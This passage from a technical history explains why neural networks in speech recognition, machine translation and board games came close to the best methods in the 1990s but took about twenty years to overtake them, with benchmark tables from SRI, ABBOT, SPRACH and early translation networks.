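# Learned methods that looked ready to win decades before they did

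## What counts as a learned method that looked ready to win?

A learned method is a computer system whose behaviour comes mostly from parameters fitted to data or experience, rather than from rules or features written by experts. The neural network is the best-known example. In 2026 neural networks lead in speech recognition, machine translation, chess and Go. Between the late 1980s and the late 1990s, researchers had already built neural networks that recognised speech about as well as the best systems of the day and played backgammon at expert level, and had made early attempts at translation, chess and Go. Outside backgammon, these networks lost to other methods, which led each field for about two decades until newer neural networks, some closely resembling the early ones, overtook them.

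It is hard to judge a new technique by its early results, as it was in 1995, because a system can come close to the best available and still be twenty years from winning. Telling such cases apart from ordinary slow progress takes a few technical ideas and a fairly strict definition.

### Neural networks, training and compute

A simple way to turn evidence into a judgement is to multiply each piece of evidence by a weight that reflects its importance and add up the results. *Neural Machine Translation* (Koehn, 2017) starts from this "linear model" and shows where it fails. Suppose a program should answer 1 when exactly one of two inputs, each 0 or 1, is 1, and 0 otherwise. No choice of weights gives the right answer in all four cases.

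A neural network gets round this limit with an intermediate layer of "hidden units". Each hidden unit takes its own weighted sum of the inputs and passes the total through a curve that squashes it, here to a value between 0 and 1. The output unit then does the same with the hidden values. Koehn's example has two hidden units. With inputs 1 and 0, one computes 3 × 1 + 4 × 0 − 2 = 1, which the curve turns into 0.73, and the other produces 0.12. The output unit weights these by 5 and −5, subtracts 2, and squashes the result to 0.74, which counts as 1 because it exceeds one half. When both inputs are 1, the output is 0.33, which counts as 0. One hidden unit behaves like a logical OR and the other like an AND, and the output unit in effect subtracts the AND from the OR. The curve is necessary because two weighted sums in a row are equivalent to a single one.

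This network has nine parameters, its weights and constants, and training means finding values for them. *Learning representations by back-propagating errors* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1986) described the procedure that made this practical for networks with hidden units. The procedure starts from small random weights and runs each training example forward through the network. It measures the error between the actual outputs *y* and the desired outputs *d* as *E* = ½ Σ (*y* − *d*)². A backward pass applies the chain rule of calculus, layer by layer from the output down, to find how fast the error changes with each weight. Each weight then moves a small step in the direction that reduces the error: Δ*w* = −ε ∂*E*/∂*w*, where ε sets the size of the step.

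Earlier learning rules could adjust only the weights that fed the output directly, so a person had to choose the intermediate features. Backpropagation let a network learn its own features. Much of the period's hope came from this, because choosing features took the most expert labour.

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run a system. It grows with the size of the network times the number of examples. One of the networks in the 1986 paper learned to detect whether a row of six binary digits was symmetrical. It had 14 connections and needed 1,425 sweeps through all 64 possible rows, or 91,200 presentations, which took a few million multiplications. A speech network of the mid-1990s, with over a million weights and millions of training patterns, needed trillions of multiplications for one pass through its data.

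### Search and evaluation in game programs

Game programs traditionally combine a search that looks ahead with an evaluation function that scores a position without playing it out. *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) explains why a chess program needs both. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so there are roughly a thousand possibilities after one move by each side and about 10^120 over a 40-move game. A machine that examined one line of play every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to choose its first move. The program therefore has to stop searching early and estimate the value of the positions it has reached.

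Shannon's illustrative estimate of a chess position gave a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. It took off half a point for each weak pawn and added a tenth of a point for each available move. The program assumes that the opponent will make the most damaging reply. In Shannon's example, White has three moves, each with three replies, and the worst outcomes for White are +1, −7 and −6, so White plays the move that guarantees at least +1. This rule is called minimax, and alpha-beta pruning speeds it up by skipping lines of play that cannot change the choice.

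Chess programs kept this plan for more than half a century. Stockfish, an open-source program that won a leading computer championship in 2016, still evaluated positions with a weighted sum of features that experts had devised, such as pawn structure and king safety, and combined this with a very fast alpha-beta search (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*).

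A neural network can do the evaluation instead. Pollack and Blair used one for backgammon in *Why did TD-Gammon Work?* It had 197 inputs to describe the position, 20 hidden units and one output, with 3,980 weights in total. Their program generated every legal move and picked the one that led to the position the network scored highest. Scoring one position takes about 4,000 multiplications, compared with a few dozen operations for a formula like Shannon's. In games where deep look-ahead helps, a learned evaluation has to be good enough to make up for the positions the program no longer has time to examine.

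Monte Carlo tree search samples many continuations and grows the search tree where the results look best, instead of looking ahead exhaustively. In *Learning to Play*, Plaat (2026), a games researcher whose generation grew up with minimax, recalls how strange it seemed in 2006 that a program could deliberately leave moves out and play better Go.

### Incumbents, challengers and false starts

The incumbent is the established method with the best results on a task at a given time, and the challenger is the newer, more fully learned method that competes with it. A crossover is the point after which the challenger beats the incumbent on the accepted test and keeps beating it. The challenger must keep winning because incumbents improve too. Chess programs, for example, kept getting stronger for two decades after IBM's Deep Blue beat the human world champion in 1997. Deep Blue's victory was not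 a crossover because its evaluation was built by hand and its opponent was a person.

A network that only assists an older system does not count as a crossover either. *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition* (Hinton, Deng and colleagues, 2012) reports that the main practical use of early networks in speech was to supply extra input features to conventional recognisers. To count, a learned method has to replace the component that does the central work, although other parts of the old system may remain, as alpha-beta search has in chess.

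A false start is an early result that led informed people to expect a crossover, which then took a decade or more to happen. This definition gives three tests.

1. The result has to fall on or near an accepted benchmark, meaning a task and a way of scoring that rival systems also face. Otherwise "close to the best" has no meaning. "Near" leaves room for a neighbouring task, as backgammon is for chess.
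2. Informed people must have expected the result to extend, and must have shown it at the time. The builders of a system count as informed, though they have a stake in the answer and their optimism deserves some discount.
3. The delay has to last at least ten years. The threshold is arbitrary, but it screens out the normal lag between a working prototype and a winning system. *From Feature to Paradigm*, a survey of neural translation, gives an example of that lag: *From Feature to Paradigm* (2018) dates the first competitive neural translation systems to 2013 and 2014, and their arrival at the state of the art to 2015.

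### The cases and their dates

| Field | Early result | Method that held the field in between | Crossover | Approximate delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech recognition | Early 1990s, networks that estimate sound probabilities | Hidden Markov models with Gaussian mixtures | By 2012 | 20 years |
| Translation | 1997, small networks that translate whole sentences | Statistical translation, mainly phrase-based | 2015–2016 | 19 years |
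| Chess and other board games after backgammon | 1992 in backgammon, 1995 attempt at chess | Hand-built evaluation with alpha-beta search | 2017–2020 | 25 years |
| Go | 1994, learning from self-play | Hand-built programs, then Monte Carlo tree search from 2006 | 2016 | 22 years |

The date when a learned method overtook older ones depends on which test one accepts. For translation, Koehn uses the field's annual public competition. Only one purely neural system entered in 2015, and it lost to the traditional ones. A year later, neural systems won for almost all language pairs. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) set a harder standard, a systematic comparison with large production systems, and noted that earlier neural work had lacked such a comparison.

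Chess has the widest margin. The learned program AlphaZero beat Stockfish in 2017, but Stockfish's developers relied on their hand-built evaluation until August 2020. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* reported that a neural evaluation was worth more than 80 points on the Elo rating scale, enough to turn an even match into an expected score of about 61%. The developers removed the hand-built version in Stockfish 16.1, and the program still dominates engine championships in 2026 with its neural evaluation. Moving the date of the win by a few years doesn't change whether a delay exceeds a decade.

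Of the four cases, speech passes the tests most clearly. In *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, Bourlard and Morgan cite a European evaluation in which a neural system from Cambridge performed slightly better than its leading European competitors. They also acknowledge that the best conventional recognisers still did better on some tasks with a lot of training data.

Board games qualify because of a learned program's success at backgammon. Pollack and Blair remarked in 1996 that TD-Gammon, Gerald Tesauro's neural backgammon program, had not led to similar breakthroughs in other games, which suggests that people had hoped it would. Go is a weaker example, and the hope there also rested largely on a different game.

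The 1997 translation models barely qualify. Koehn concludes that nobody trained them on enough data to get reasonable results beyond toy examples, so they had no result near a benchmark, and there is little evidence that outsiders expected them to succeed. This report includes them mainly because their designs resemble the ones that won.

### Learning on both sides

In chess, the contest was roughly between learning and hand-written rules, although even there the programmers tuned some of the weights automatically. In speech and translation, the incumbents also learned from data, so the contest was between different learned methods.

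The conventional speech recogniser used a hidden Markov model, which treats an utterance as a sequence of unobserved states, each standing for a piece of a speech sound. The model needs probabilities for moving from one state to the next, and for each state producing the recorded sound. Gaussian mixtures, which are weighted sums of bell curves, supplied the sound probabilities. An algorithm fitted all of these numbers to recordings, and Hinton and colleagues call its introduction the biggest single advance in the history of speech recognition. Engineers chose the shape of the curves and designed the preprocessing of the waveform, which discarded whatever they considered irrelevant. The neural challenger of the 1990s, the hybrid recogniser, replaced only the mixtures and kept the hidden Markov model to handle timing and word sequence.

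Translation followed a similar pattern. *Neural Machine Translation* (Stahlberg, 2019) describes the established method as relying mainly on models built from counts. Experts divided the job into components, such as one for the fluency of the output, one for the translation of phrases and one for word order. The contents of each component and the weights for combining them came from data. The new method replaced all the components with a single large network.

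These were therefore contests between more and less engineered forms of learning. A speech researcher who stayed with Gaussian mixtures in 1995 was still using machine learning. The mixtures were easy to fit, and researchers had spent years refining them. In 2012, Hinton and colleagues still thought the mixtures' success made them hard for any new method to beat.

### Selection by hindsight

All four cases are on the list because the learned method eventually won. Early work that led nowhere is much harder to find, since few people write its history. Bourlard and Morgan's survey gives some idea of how much there was. Besides hybrid recognisers, researchers were working on networks that predicted the next slice of sound from the previous ones, networks built to reproduce the hidden Markov algorithms, and networks that converted a new speaker's voice into a familiar one. Some of these probably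 looked as promising as the approach that later histories describe.

For this reason the cases cannot show how often a promising method eventually wins. If ten methods looked equally good around 1990 and only these four succeeded, the success rate was 40%. If a hundred methods looked that good, it was 4%. Nobody seems to have counted them. Within each field, though, we can compare the conditions under which a network failed with those under which a similar one succeeded. Learned methods that won without a long wait, as in backgammon, offer a further check.

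Hindsight also changes how the early work looks. Plaat recalls that games researchers widely thought neural networks were too slow and too inaccurate to be useful, and that many master's theses by "stubborn students" had confirmed this. After 2016 those theses looked like premature attempts at the right idea, but they would have looked like sensible evidence against a bad idea if some other technique had mastered Go. Koehn notes that the translation models of 1997 are strikingly similar to those of twenty years later, but nobody could have made that comparison in 1997.

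## Why did neural networks not take over speech recognition in the 1990s?

In 1992 a hybrid recogniser matched a good conventional one while using a quarter as many parameters. Six years later, on broadcast news, the best conventional recognisers made about a third fewer errors than a hybrid built jointly by several leading neural network groups. The two designs differed mainly in the component that scores sounds. What that component did and what engineers had attached to it help explain why the hybrid fell behind.

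### The conventional recogniser

A speech recogniser first cuts the recording into short frames, often 100 per second, and reduces each frame to a list of numbers that describe its spectrum. *Combining Neural Networks and Hidden Markov Models for Continuous Speech Recognition*, by Cohen, Rumelhart and colleagues, describes the conventional system DECIPHER, from the research institute SRI International. DECIPHER used 26 numbers per frame for the shape of the spectrum, the loudness, and how fast each was changing.

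The program then looks for the word sequence *M* that is most probable given the frames *X*. Bayes' rule splits this probability into parts that are easier to estimate:

P(*M* | *X*) = p(*X* | *M*) P(*M*) / p(*X*)

The denominator is the same for every candidate sentence, so the program can ignore it. A language model supplies P(*M*) from counts of short word sequences in a large body of text. The acoustic model supplies p(*X* | *M*), the probability that someone saying those words would produce those sounds.

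The program computes this second quantity with a hidden Markov model. A dictionary gives each word as a sequence of phones, the individual sounds of speech, and the model represents each phone by a few successive states, typically three for its beginning, middle and end. A state can repeat, so a phone can last for any number of frames. The calculation requires p(*x* | *q*), the probability density of frame *x* given state *q*, for every frame and every state.

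In the conventional design, a Gaussian mixture computes that density. Each bell curve in the mixture has a mean, which is one typical version of the sound, and a spread around it. A state needs several curves because men, women, fast talkers and people with different accents produce the same phone differently. During training, the program uses transcripts to work out which frames of the recordings belong to which states, refits the curves to those frames, and repeats.

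To recognise a new utterance, the program uses dynamic programming, which Bourlard and Morgan describe as a repeated local choice. At each frame, and for each state, the program compares the states that could have come just before. For each of these, it adds the score of the best path to that state and the score of the transition from it. It keeps the best total, adds the score of the current frame, and stores a pointer to the previous state on that path. At the end of the utterance, it starts from the best final score and follows the pointers back to recover the words. The amount of computation grows with the number of states and frames, and the program never has to list the possible sentences.

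This search depends on the false assumptions that the sound is constant within a state and that each frame is independent of its neighbours once the state is known. Bourlard and Morgan call the first clearly wrong for natural speech, but accept it because it permits powerful statistical methods.

Engineers could partly compensate by adding more states. The tongue and lips move from one sound towards the next, so a phone sounds different depending on its neighbours. Conventional systems therefore kept a separate model for each phone in each context. A phone together with its left and right neighbours is called a triphone. DECIPHER's 69 phone classes gave 69³, or 328,509, possible triphones, most of which occurred rarely or never in the training recordings.

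SRI dealt with the shortage by blending its most specific models with more general ones. The rival HTK system from Cambridge University grouped similar states and let each group share one mixture (Pye, Woodland and Young, 1995, *Large vocabulary multilingual speech recognition using HTK*). A decision tree does the grouping. It starts with all the examples of a phone in one group and tries splitting them with questions about the neighbouring sounds, such as whether the next one is nasal. It fits a bell curve to each of the two resulting groups, keeps the question that improves the fit most, and repeats until no question helps enough. The final groups are called tied states. The tree can also sort a triphone that never occurred in training, so every context gets a model.

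### The hybrid recogniser

In the hybrid, a neural network replaced the mixtures. The version that SRI built with the International Computer Science Institute in Berkeley (ICSI) took in nine successive frames at once, each with 26 values, for a total of 234 inputs. It had 1,000 hidden units, 69 outputs (one for each phone class), and about 300,000 parameters.

Training such a network requires a correct phone label for every frame, and nobody had labelled the recordings frame by frame. The researchers used the conventional DECIPHER system to align each known transcript with its recording, and treated the resulting labels as correct. The desired output was 1 for the labelled phone and 0 for the other 68.

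A network trained this way learns to estimate probabilities. Suppose frames of a certain kind belong to a given phone 60% of the time. If the network outputs *g* for such frames, its average squared error is 0.6(1 − *g*)² + 0.4*g*², which equals (*g* − 0.6)² + 0.24 and is smallest when *g* = 0.6. Bourlard and Morgan prove the general result for a network that has enough parameters and is trained to the minimum error. They add that in practice the outputs come close to the true probabilities even when training stops somewhat short of that minimum.

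The network thus produces P(*q* | *x*), the probability of the state given the sound, while the hidden Markov model needs the reverse, p(*x* | *q*). Bayes' rule connects the two:

p(*x* | *q*) / p(*x*) = P(*q* | *x*) / P(*q*)

The left side is the scaled likelihood. It differs from what the model needs only by the factor p(*x*), which is the same for every state and so does not affect which path scores highest. The recogniser therefore divides each network output by the share of training frames with that label.

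The division can change which sound ranks first. Suppose the network gives a common vowel a probability of 0.6 and a rarer consonant 0.3, and the vowel makes up 6% of the training frames and the consonant 2%. The scaled likelihoods are 0.6 / 0.06 = 10 and 0.3 / 0.02 = 15, so the consonant now ranks first. The network gave the vowel a higher probability partly because that vowel is common. The dictionary and the language model already account for how common each word and its sounds are, so without the division the recogniser would count that frequency twice.

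The approach was attractive for three reasons. Gaussian training fits each state to its own examples and ignores the competing states, whereas each example shown to a network raises the correct output and lowers the wrong ones. The nine-frame window lets the network use the relation between neighbouring frames, which the conventional model assumes does not exist. All the phones share one hidden layer, so what the network learns about one sound can help it recognise another.

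However, when SRI's researchers had the network make finer distinctions, with 200 outputs, one for each state of each phone, word errors rose by almost 30%. ICSI had a similar result. Cohen and colleagues blamed the training method, because the alignment could put a state boundary between two almost identical frames in the middle of a vowel. The frames then had different labels, and training was wasted on teaching the network to tell them apart.

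They solved this by giving the network several output layers on top of one shared hidden layer. Each output layer handled one position within the phone and one type of neighbouring sound, with eight types for the sound before and eight for the sound after. An output layer learned only to distinguish between phones, not between parts of the same phone. The researchers first trained a network without context, copied its weights into all the output layers, and then adjusted only the connections into those layers. The resulting context-dependent network had 1.4 million parameters.

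### Results on a thousand-word task

SRI and ICSI tested these networks on Resource Management, a US defence research benchmark of read sentences with a vocabulary of 998 words. The training set had 3,990 sentences. The score is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words spoken. Each pair of figures in the table gives the error rate first with no grammar, then with a simple grammar that allows only certain pairs of words.

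| System | Parameters | February 1991 test | September 1992, first test | September 1992, second test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network without context | 0.3 million | 24.7% / 5.8% | 31.5% / 10.9% | 30.9% / 9.5% |
| Network with context | 1.4 million | 18.4% / 4.7% | 27.1% / 7.6% | 24.9% / 6.6% |
| Gaussian mixtures with context | 5.5 million | 19.3% / 3.8% | 29.2% / 10.1% | 26.6% / 7.0% |
| Simple network and Gaussian mixtures combined | 6.1 million | 15.9% / 3.2% | 25.4% / 7.7% | 21.5% / 5.7% |

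The context-dependent network beat the Gaussian system in five of the six comparisons, although it distinguished far fewer contexts. Most of the margins were small. The combined system, which used a larger version of the simple network, beat the Gaussian system in all six.

These results gave reasonable grounds for optimism. The Gaussian baseline was a state-of-the-art recogniser from the same laboratory, and the network had matched it with only a rough treatment of context. SRI planned to add finer contexts and expected the network to outperform even the combined system.

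The network's computing requirements were less clear. According to Cohen and colleagues, it needed much more arithmetic than the Gaussian mixtures in both training and recognition, but Bourlard and Morgan counted low processor and memory use among the hybrid's advantages. They were probably thinking of the simplest hybrids, which have so few states that the search is quick, while SRI's Gaussian system drew on a shared pool of bell curves and needed unusually little computation.

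### ABBOT in 1993 and 1995

Cambridge University's engineering department had a neural group and a Gaussian group, and both entered the main international tests. The neural group's system, ABBOT, was built around a recurrent network, which *Connectionist Acoustic Modelling in the ABBOT System* (Cook, Robinson and Christie, 1998) describes. At each step, the network receives the current frame and its own internal state from the previous step. It produces a probability for every phone and a new internal state, which carries information forward to the next frame. The output is delayed by four frames, so the network also receives a little of the audio that follows each sound.

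One of these networks had an internal state of 256 numbers and only about 80,000 parameters, according to *Connectionist Speech Recognition of Broadcast News* (Robinson, Cook and colleagues, 2000). Later versions of ABBOT used two networks, one processing the recording forwards and the other backwards, and averaged the logarithms of their outputs. In one of Cook and colleagues' tests, this reduced errors by 17%. The group's *Recent improvements to the Abbot large vocabulary CSR system* described it as a major advantage that the system performed well without context-dependent models and with many fewer parameters than comparable Gaussian systems.

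ABBOT's first big test was a November 1993 evaluation for ARPA, the US defence research agency. On the smaller of its two main tasks, ten people each read 20 sentences from the *Wall Street Journal* with a vocabulary of 5,000 words. All entrants had to submit a result using the same grammar and about 7,200 training sentences. Pallett, Fiscus and colleagues list ABBOT at 13.5% word error in *1993 Benchmark Tests for the ARPA Spoken Language Program*. The best system was HTK, from the Gaussian group in the same department, at 8.7%. A Boston University system scored 10.3% and one from Philips scored 12.3%. The highest error was 17.7%, apparently from ICSI's system, the only other hybrid in the test.

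An early version of ABBOT made 55% more errors than the best Gaussian system in its first major international comparison. The group improved it soon after the test. Hochberg, Renals and colleagues (1994), in *Large vocabulary continuous speech recognition using a hybrid connectionist-HMM system*, credit the gains to better modelling of how long phones last and to combining several networks.

By 1995 ABBOT seemed to have caught up. *Multi-lingual assessment of speaker independent large vocabulary speech-recognition systems* (Steeneken and van Leeuwen, 1995) describes SQALE, a project funded by the European Commission that compared four recognisers in four languages. ABBOT's rivals included HTK and a recogniser from the French laboratory LIMSI, which Lamel, Adda-Decker and Gauvain had adapted to British English and German (*Issues in large vocabulary, multilingual speech recognition*, 1995).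 The organisers specified the training recordings, dictionaries and language models, so differences in the scores came mostly from the acoustic models and the search. Bourlard and Morgan cite this evaluation as a narrow win for the Cambridge network.

The lead was narrow and the test was small. The British English part had 200 sentences, ten from each of 20 speakers. After the 1993 evaluation, which used test sets of the same size, Pallett and colleagues noted that larger ones would have been more informative because many differences between systems were not statistically significant. The conditions may also have suited a compact model. The British training set had only 13.4 hours of speech from 92 people, recorded in a quiet room with a good microphone, and a system with millions of parameters may have needed more data to perform at its best.

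Cook and colleagues later tested a stronger version of ABBOT, which distinguished 465 phones in context, on the same British data. Its error rate was 15.8%, falling to 13.8% when they added networks trained on a second description of the sound. The 1998 system's scores are weak evidence about the margin in 1995, but they show that the design could still be improved.

The European funders regarded the matter as settled. The next collaboration was SPRACH, and its project description in CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, states that hybrids had proved competitive with the state of the art in SQALE and on ARPA's North American Business News recordings. Those recordings were an unlimited-vocabulary benchmark separate from the 1993 test.

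### Broadcast News, 1998

SPRACH, which included the Cambridge and Berkeley groups, entered the 1998 evaluation on American television and radio news. This was a much harder task than recognising newspaper sentences read aloud. The programmes mixed studio announcers with telephone interviews, background music and unrehearsed talk, and the recordings came without markers showing where one speaker stopped and the next began.

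The hybrid had also grown. SPRACH combined four recurrent networks with a feedforward network of 8,000 hidden units and about 2.5 million parameters. The two types of network used different descriptions of the sound so that they would make different mistakes. The system decoded the speech three times with different combinations of networks, and a voting procedure merged the three transcripts, giving more weight to words with higher confidence scores.

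Ellis (1998), in *Some aspects of the ICSI 1998 Broadcast News effort*, lists the official word error rates of all nine groups on the two test sets:

| Group | Test set 1 | Test set 2 |
|---|---|---|
| LIMSI | 13.8% | 13.3% |
| Cambridge HTK | 14.2% | 13.5% |
| IBM | 14.5% | 12.4% |
| BBN | 15.2% | 14.2% |
| Dragon | 15.7% | 13.4% |
| Philips and RWTH Aachen | 18.5% | 16.8% |
| SPRACH | 21.7% | 20.0% |
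| SRI | 22.1% | 20.1% |
| OGI and Fonix | 27.9% | 23.6% |

Robinson and colleagues put SPRACH's error "some 30%" above that of the best systems, but in the official scores SPRACH made 50% more errors than IBM on the first set and 61% more on the second. The 30% figure may instead reflect how many fewer errors IBM made than SPRACH, which was 33% on the first set and 38% on the second. When the group reran its system with a different method for dividing up the audio, the error fell only to 21.2% and 19.6%.

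The hybrid also did worse when computing time was limited. In a separate category where systems could take no more than ten times the length of the recording, SPRACH had error rates of 26.2% and 23.8%, against 16.8% and 15.5% for HTK. The ratio was the same as before, which counts against the idea that hybrids would win where speed mattered.

### Speaker adaptation

Robinson and colleagues said much of the gap arose because the leading Gaussian systems adjusted to each new voice and recording condition and SPRACH did not.

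The standard method was maximum likelihood linear regression (MLLR), which Leggetter and Woodland published in 1995. A Gaussian system has thousands of bell curves, each with a mean μ, which is a typical sound written as a list of numbers. MLLR replaces every mean with *A*μ + *b*, choosing the matrix *A* and the vector *b* that make the new speaker's recording most probable. If each frame has 26 numbers, *A* has 676 entries and *b* has 26. The program can estimate these 702 values from a short stretch of speech, using its own first attempt at a transcript. Because the same values shift every curve, they also adjust the means of sounds the speaker has not yet made.

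This method doesn't work for a neural network. A network's weights mark out boundaries between phones, and none of them represents a typical sound that could be moved towards the new speaker. The network also estimates the probability of a phone given the sound, not the probability of the sound, so there is no likelihood of the new recording for the method to maximise. The available alternative was to continue ordinary training on the new speaker's voice, which meant adjusting many weights using very little speech, with labels that might be wrong.

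There is good evidence that adaptation mattered this much. In the 1993 ARPA evaluation, before MLLR was introduced, BBN adapted its recogniser to non-native speakers of English with 40 sentences from each, and the error fell from 32.0% to 14.5%. Dragon's recogniser adapted as it went, without the correct transcripts, and reduced its error on the first 25 sentences from 19.4% to 15.5%.

SPRACH's errors were also concentrated where adaptation would have helped. On development data, a combination of its networks had an error rate of 14.3% on prepared studio speech and 32.3% on everything else. Ellis found that a network trained only on women had an error rate of 28.3% on female speakers and 53.1% on male speakers. When he trained separate networks for women and men and let the program choose between them and a general network, the error rate fell from 32.1% to 30.5%. This crude form of adaptation,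 with only two kinds of speaker, removed 5% of the errors. Choosing the best network with hindsight would have lowered the error rate to 28.7%.

But adaptation cannot be the whole explanation. The shared 1993 condition prohibited it for everyone, and ABBOT still made 55% more errors than HTK, a ratio close to that of 1998. SRI, whose recogniser used Gaussian mixtures, did no better than SPRACH on broadcast news, so results also depended heavily on how much a group had refined its system. Robinson and colleagues say they had chosen to work on other things.

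Two other differences probably contributed. HTK modelled a large number of tied states, while the Cambridge and Berkeley researchers found that their networks worked best with few states, and mostly used phones without context. SPRACH's networks were also still improving with every increase in size and training data at the time of the evaluation, whereas the best Gaussian systems had years of work behind each part. Most of that work, including MLLR, relied on having Gaussians to adjust.

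### The crossover, 2009 to 2012

During the next decade, Gaussian mixture systems gained some of the advantages of neural networks. Engineers learned to train them discriminatively, making the correct transcript more likely relative to its competitors. This kind of training had been one of the main arguments for networks. Engineers also fed network outputs into Gaussian systems as additional inputs, which Hinton and colleagues described in 2012 as the main practical use of networks. These combined systems benefited from the network and could still use MLLR.

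In 2009 researchers at the University of Toronto returned to the hybrid, using several hidden layers instead of one. They first trained the layers one at a time, without labels, each to model the patterns in the layer below, and then trained the whole network by backpropagation. On TIMIT, a small benchmark scored on phones instead of words, the network made fewer errors than the earlier published systems they compared it with.

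TIMIT was too small to persuade people who built large recognisers. They were persuaded by a result from Microsoft, where Seide, Li and Yu (2011) tested deep networks on Switchboard, a collection of telephone conversations between strangers. When both systems were trained on about 300 hours of speech, the deep network had an error rate of 18.5%, about a third lower than the 27.4% of a discriminatively trained Gaussian system. The network had seven hidden layers of 2,048 units each and 9,304 outputs, giving it about 45 million weights, roughly 18 times as many as SPRACH's largest network.

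Each of the network's 9,304 outputs stood for one tied state from the same kind of decision tree that the Gaussian systems used, so the network now treated context as fully as they did. This reversed a finding of the 1990s, when SRI's network had become worse with 200 outputs and SPRACH had kept mostly to a few dozen phones.

The comparison favoured the network in one respect, because neither system adapted to the speaker and adaptation was one of the Gaussian system's best tools. Both transcribed the calls in a single pass. In the 2012 review by Hinton and colleagues, a Gaussian system trained on 2,000 hours of speech reached an error rate of 18.6% on the same Switchboard test, so it needed more than six times the data to match the network. The review also gives results for 50 hours of broadcast news, where IBM's Gaussian system used its full set of adaptation methods. The deep network's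 error rate there was only slightly lower, at 17.5% compared with 18.8%.

By then adaptation was also less of an obstacle for networks. Engineers had developed a form of linear regression that transforms the frames instead of the means, and a network can take the transformed frames as input just as a mixture can. Mixtures still had an advantage in adaptation, but it was no longer large enough to decide which method worked better overall. The 2012 review by researchers from Toronto, Microsoft, Google and IBM reported that deep networks were ahead on every large task the groups had tried, which makes 2012 a sensible date for the crossover.

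These systems kept much of the 1990s hybrid unchanged, including the dictionary, the language model and the dynamic programming search. The hidden Markov model still handled timing and word order. The network took a window of neighbouring frames as input, as before, and learned by backpropagation from labels that a Gaussian recogniser had produced. The system still divided each network output by the frequency of its state to obtain a scaled likelihood. The differences were in the number of layers, the number and type of outputs, the layer-by-layer start to training, and the amount of speech and computation.

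ABBOT's recurrent design was not part of this first success. Graves, Mohamed and Hinton (2013) wrote that recurrent networks had so far been disappointing in speech recognition and that deep feedforward networks gave better results. They proposed recurrent networks with several layers, and training methods that did not need a frame-by-frame alignment. The leading recognisers of 2025 and 2026 have also dropped the hidden Markov model. They use large neural networks to turn sound directly into text, often with a language model generating the words, and their average word error rates are below 6% on mixed English test sets.

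## Why did neural machine translation go nowhere in the 1990s?

Neural speech recognisers competed with the best systems of the 1990s, but neural translators did not. They translated sentences about coloured shapes, or about people walking to houses, using a few dozen words in each language, while statistical systems were already learning from the debates of the Canadian parliament. One neural design from 1997 did closely resemble the networks that took over translation in 2016. Researchers did not develop it further, mainly because they lacked the computing power to train it on real text, and a method that needed much less computation could already use that text.

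### The early networks

The simplest networks had a fixed slot for each word. *A Natural Language Translation Neural Network* (Koncar and Guthrie, 1994) used eight slots for an English sentence and six for its Serbo-Croatian translation, and coded each word as six binary digits. A small grammar generated all the sentences, such as "The child runs quickly to the large house". The network had to learn, among other things, that Serbo-Croatian adjectives and nouns change their endings depending on the preposition. After training on 10,000 sentences, it translated 98 of 100 test sentences without a mistake. R. B. Allen's 1987 English-Spanish network, trained on 3,310 sentences about giving and offering things, got an average of 1.3 words wrong per test sentence.

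Koncar and Guthrie's result was fragile. Ordinary backpropagation had given them poor results, so they grew the network a few units at a time. At one stage, a version with 70 hidden units got 18% of the test sentences wrong and a version with 90 got 78% wrong. The grammar could produce only 24,750 sentences, and the network had trained on 40% of them. The network also couldn't handle sentences too long for its fixed slots.

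A recursive network avoids the length limit by applying the same small network repeatedly. Jordan Pollack's recursive auto-associative memory of 1990 could store a sentence such as "dogs chase cats" this way. An encoder combines a vector (a fixed-length list of numbers) for the empty sentence with the code for "dogs" into a new vector of the same length. It then adds "chase" and "cats" in the same way, so that one vector represents the whole sentence. A decoder reverses the process by splitting the final vector into "cats" and a vector for "dogs chase", then repeating the step until it reaches the empty sentence. Training adjusts the encoder and decoder until the output words match the input words.

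Chrisman (1991), in *Learning recursive distributed representations for holistic computation*, adapted this memory to translation. Chrisman joined an English memory and a Spanish memory at the hidden layer and trained them together, so that an English sentence and its Spanish equivalent ended up with the same vector. The program could then encode a sentence with the English encoder and decode it with the Spanish decoder. The more obvious approach was to train the two memories separately, then train a third network to convert English vectors into Spanish ones. Chrisman objected that the separate memories would develop their vectors independently, so the conversion could be arbitrarily complicated and very hard to learn. Chrisman demonstrated the joint method on a simple set of paired sentences.

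In *Recursive hetero-associative memories for translation*, Forcada and Ñeco (1997) dropped the requirement that the network reproduce its own input. An encoder built a vector from the source sentence, and a decoder produced the translation directly from that vector. They found this easier to train than a pair of Pollack's memories, although they too tried it only on simple tasks.

This is the outline of the encoder-decoder that other researchers introduced in 2014. Forcada (2017), in *Making sense of neural machine translation*, calls the two designs "coincidentally similar" and illustrates the later one with the sentence "My flight is delayed." The encoder takes in one word at a time and updates its vector, much as the 1997 design did. The decoder then gives a probability to every word in the Spanish vocabulary, and the program outputs the most likely one, "Mi". The decoder takes in that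 word and its own current state, gives new probabilities, and outputs "vuelo". It continues until the most likely next item is an end marker.

### A win on a toy task

The best-documented network of the period came from two Spanish universities. *Machine Translation using Neural Networks and Finite-State Models* (Castaño, Casacuberta and Vidal, 1997) describes an Elman network, a simple recurrent network of the same general kind as ABBOT's. At each step it took in one source word with several neighbours on either side and produced one word of the translation. It had one output unit for each target-language word and another for the end of the sentence, and the unit with the highest value determined the output. The network started translating before it had taken in the whole sentence, so it resembles the 2014 design less closely than Forcada and Ñeco's does.

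The sentences described simple pictures, with a vocabulary of about 30 words. In the harder version of the task, objects could also appear or disappear. A Spanish sentence might begin with "se elimina" ("is removed") and then describe a large circle above a medium dark square and a triangle. The verb comes last in the English translation, so the network had to retain it throughout the sentence.

Castaño and colleagues compared the network with finite-state translators, which their group also developed. A finite-state translator is a set of states connected by arrows. Each source word moves the program along an arrow to a new state and adds zero or more words to the output. An algorithm learned the states and arrows from the sentence pairs used to train the network. The table shows the share of 6,000 new Spanish sentences that each method translated into English exactly right.

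| Task | Training pairs | Neural network | Best finite-state translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Describing a picture | 500 | 86.7% | 18.9% |
| Describing a picture | 1,500 | 97.9% | 58.7% |
| Describing and changing a picture | 500 | 53.1% | 1.1% |
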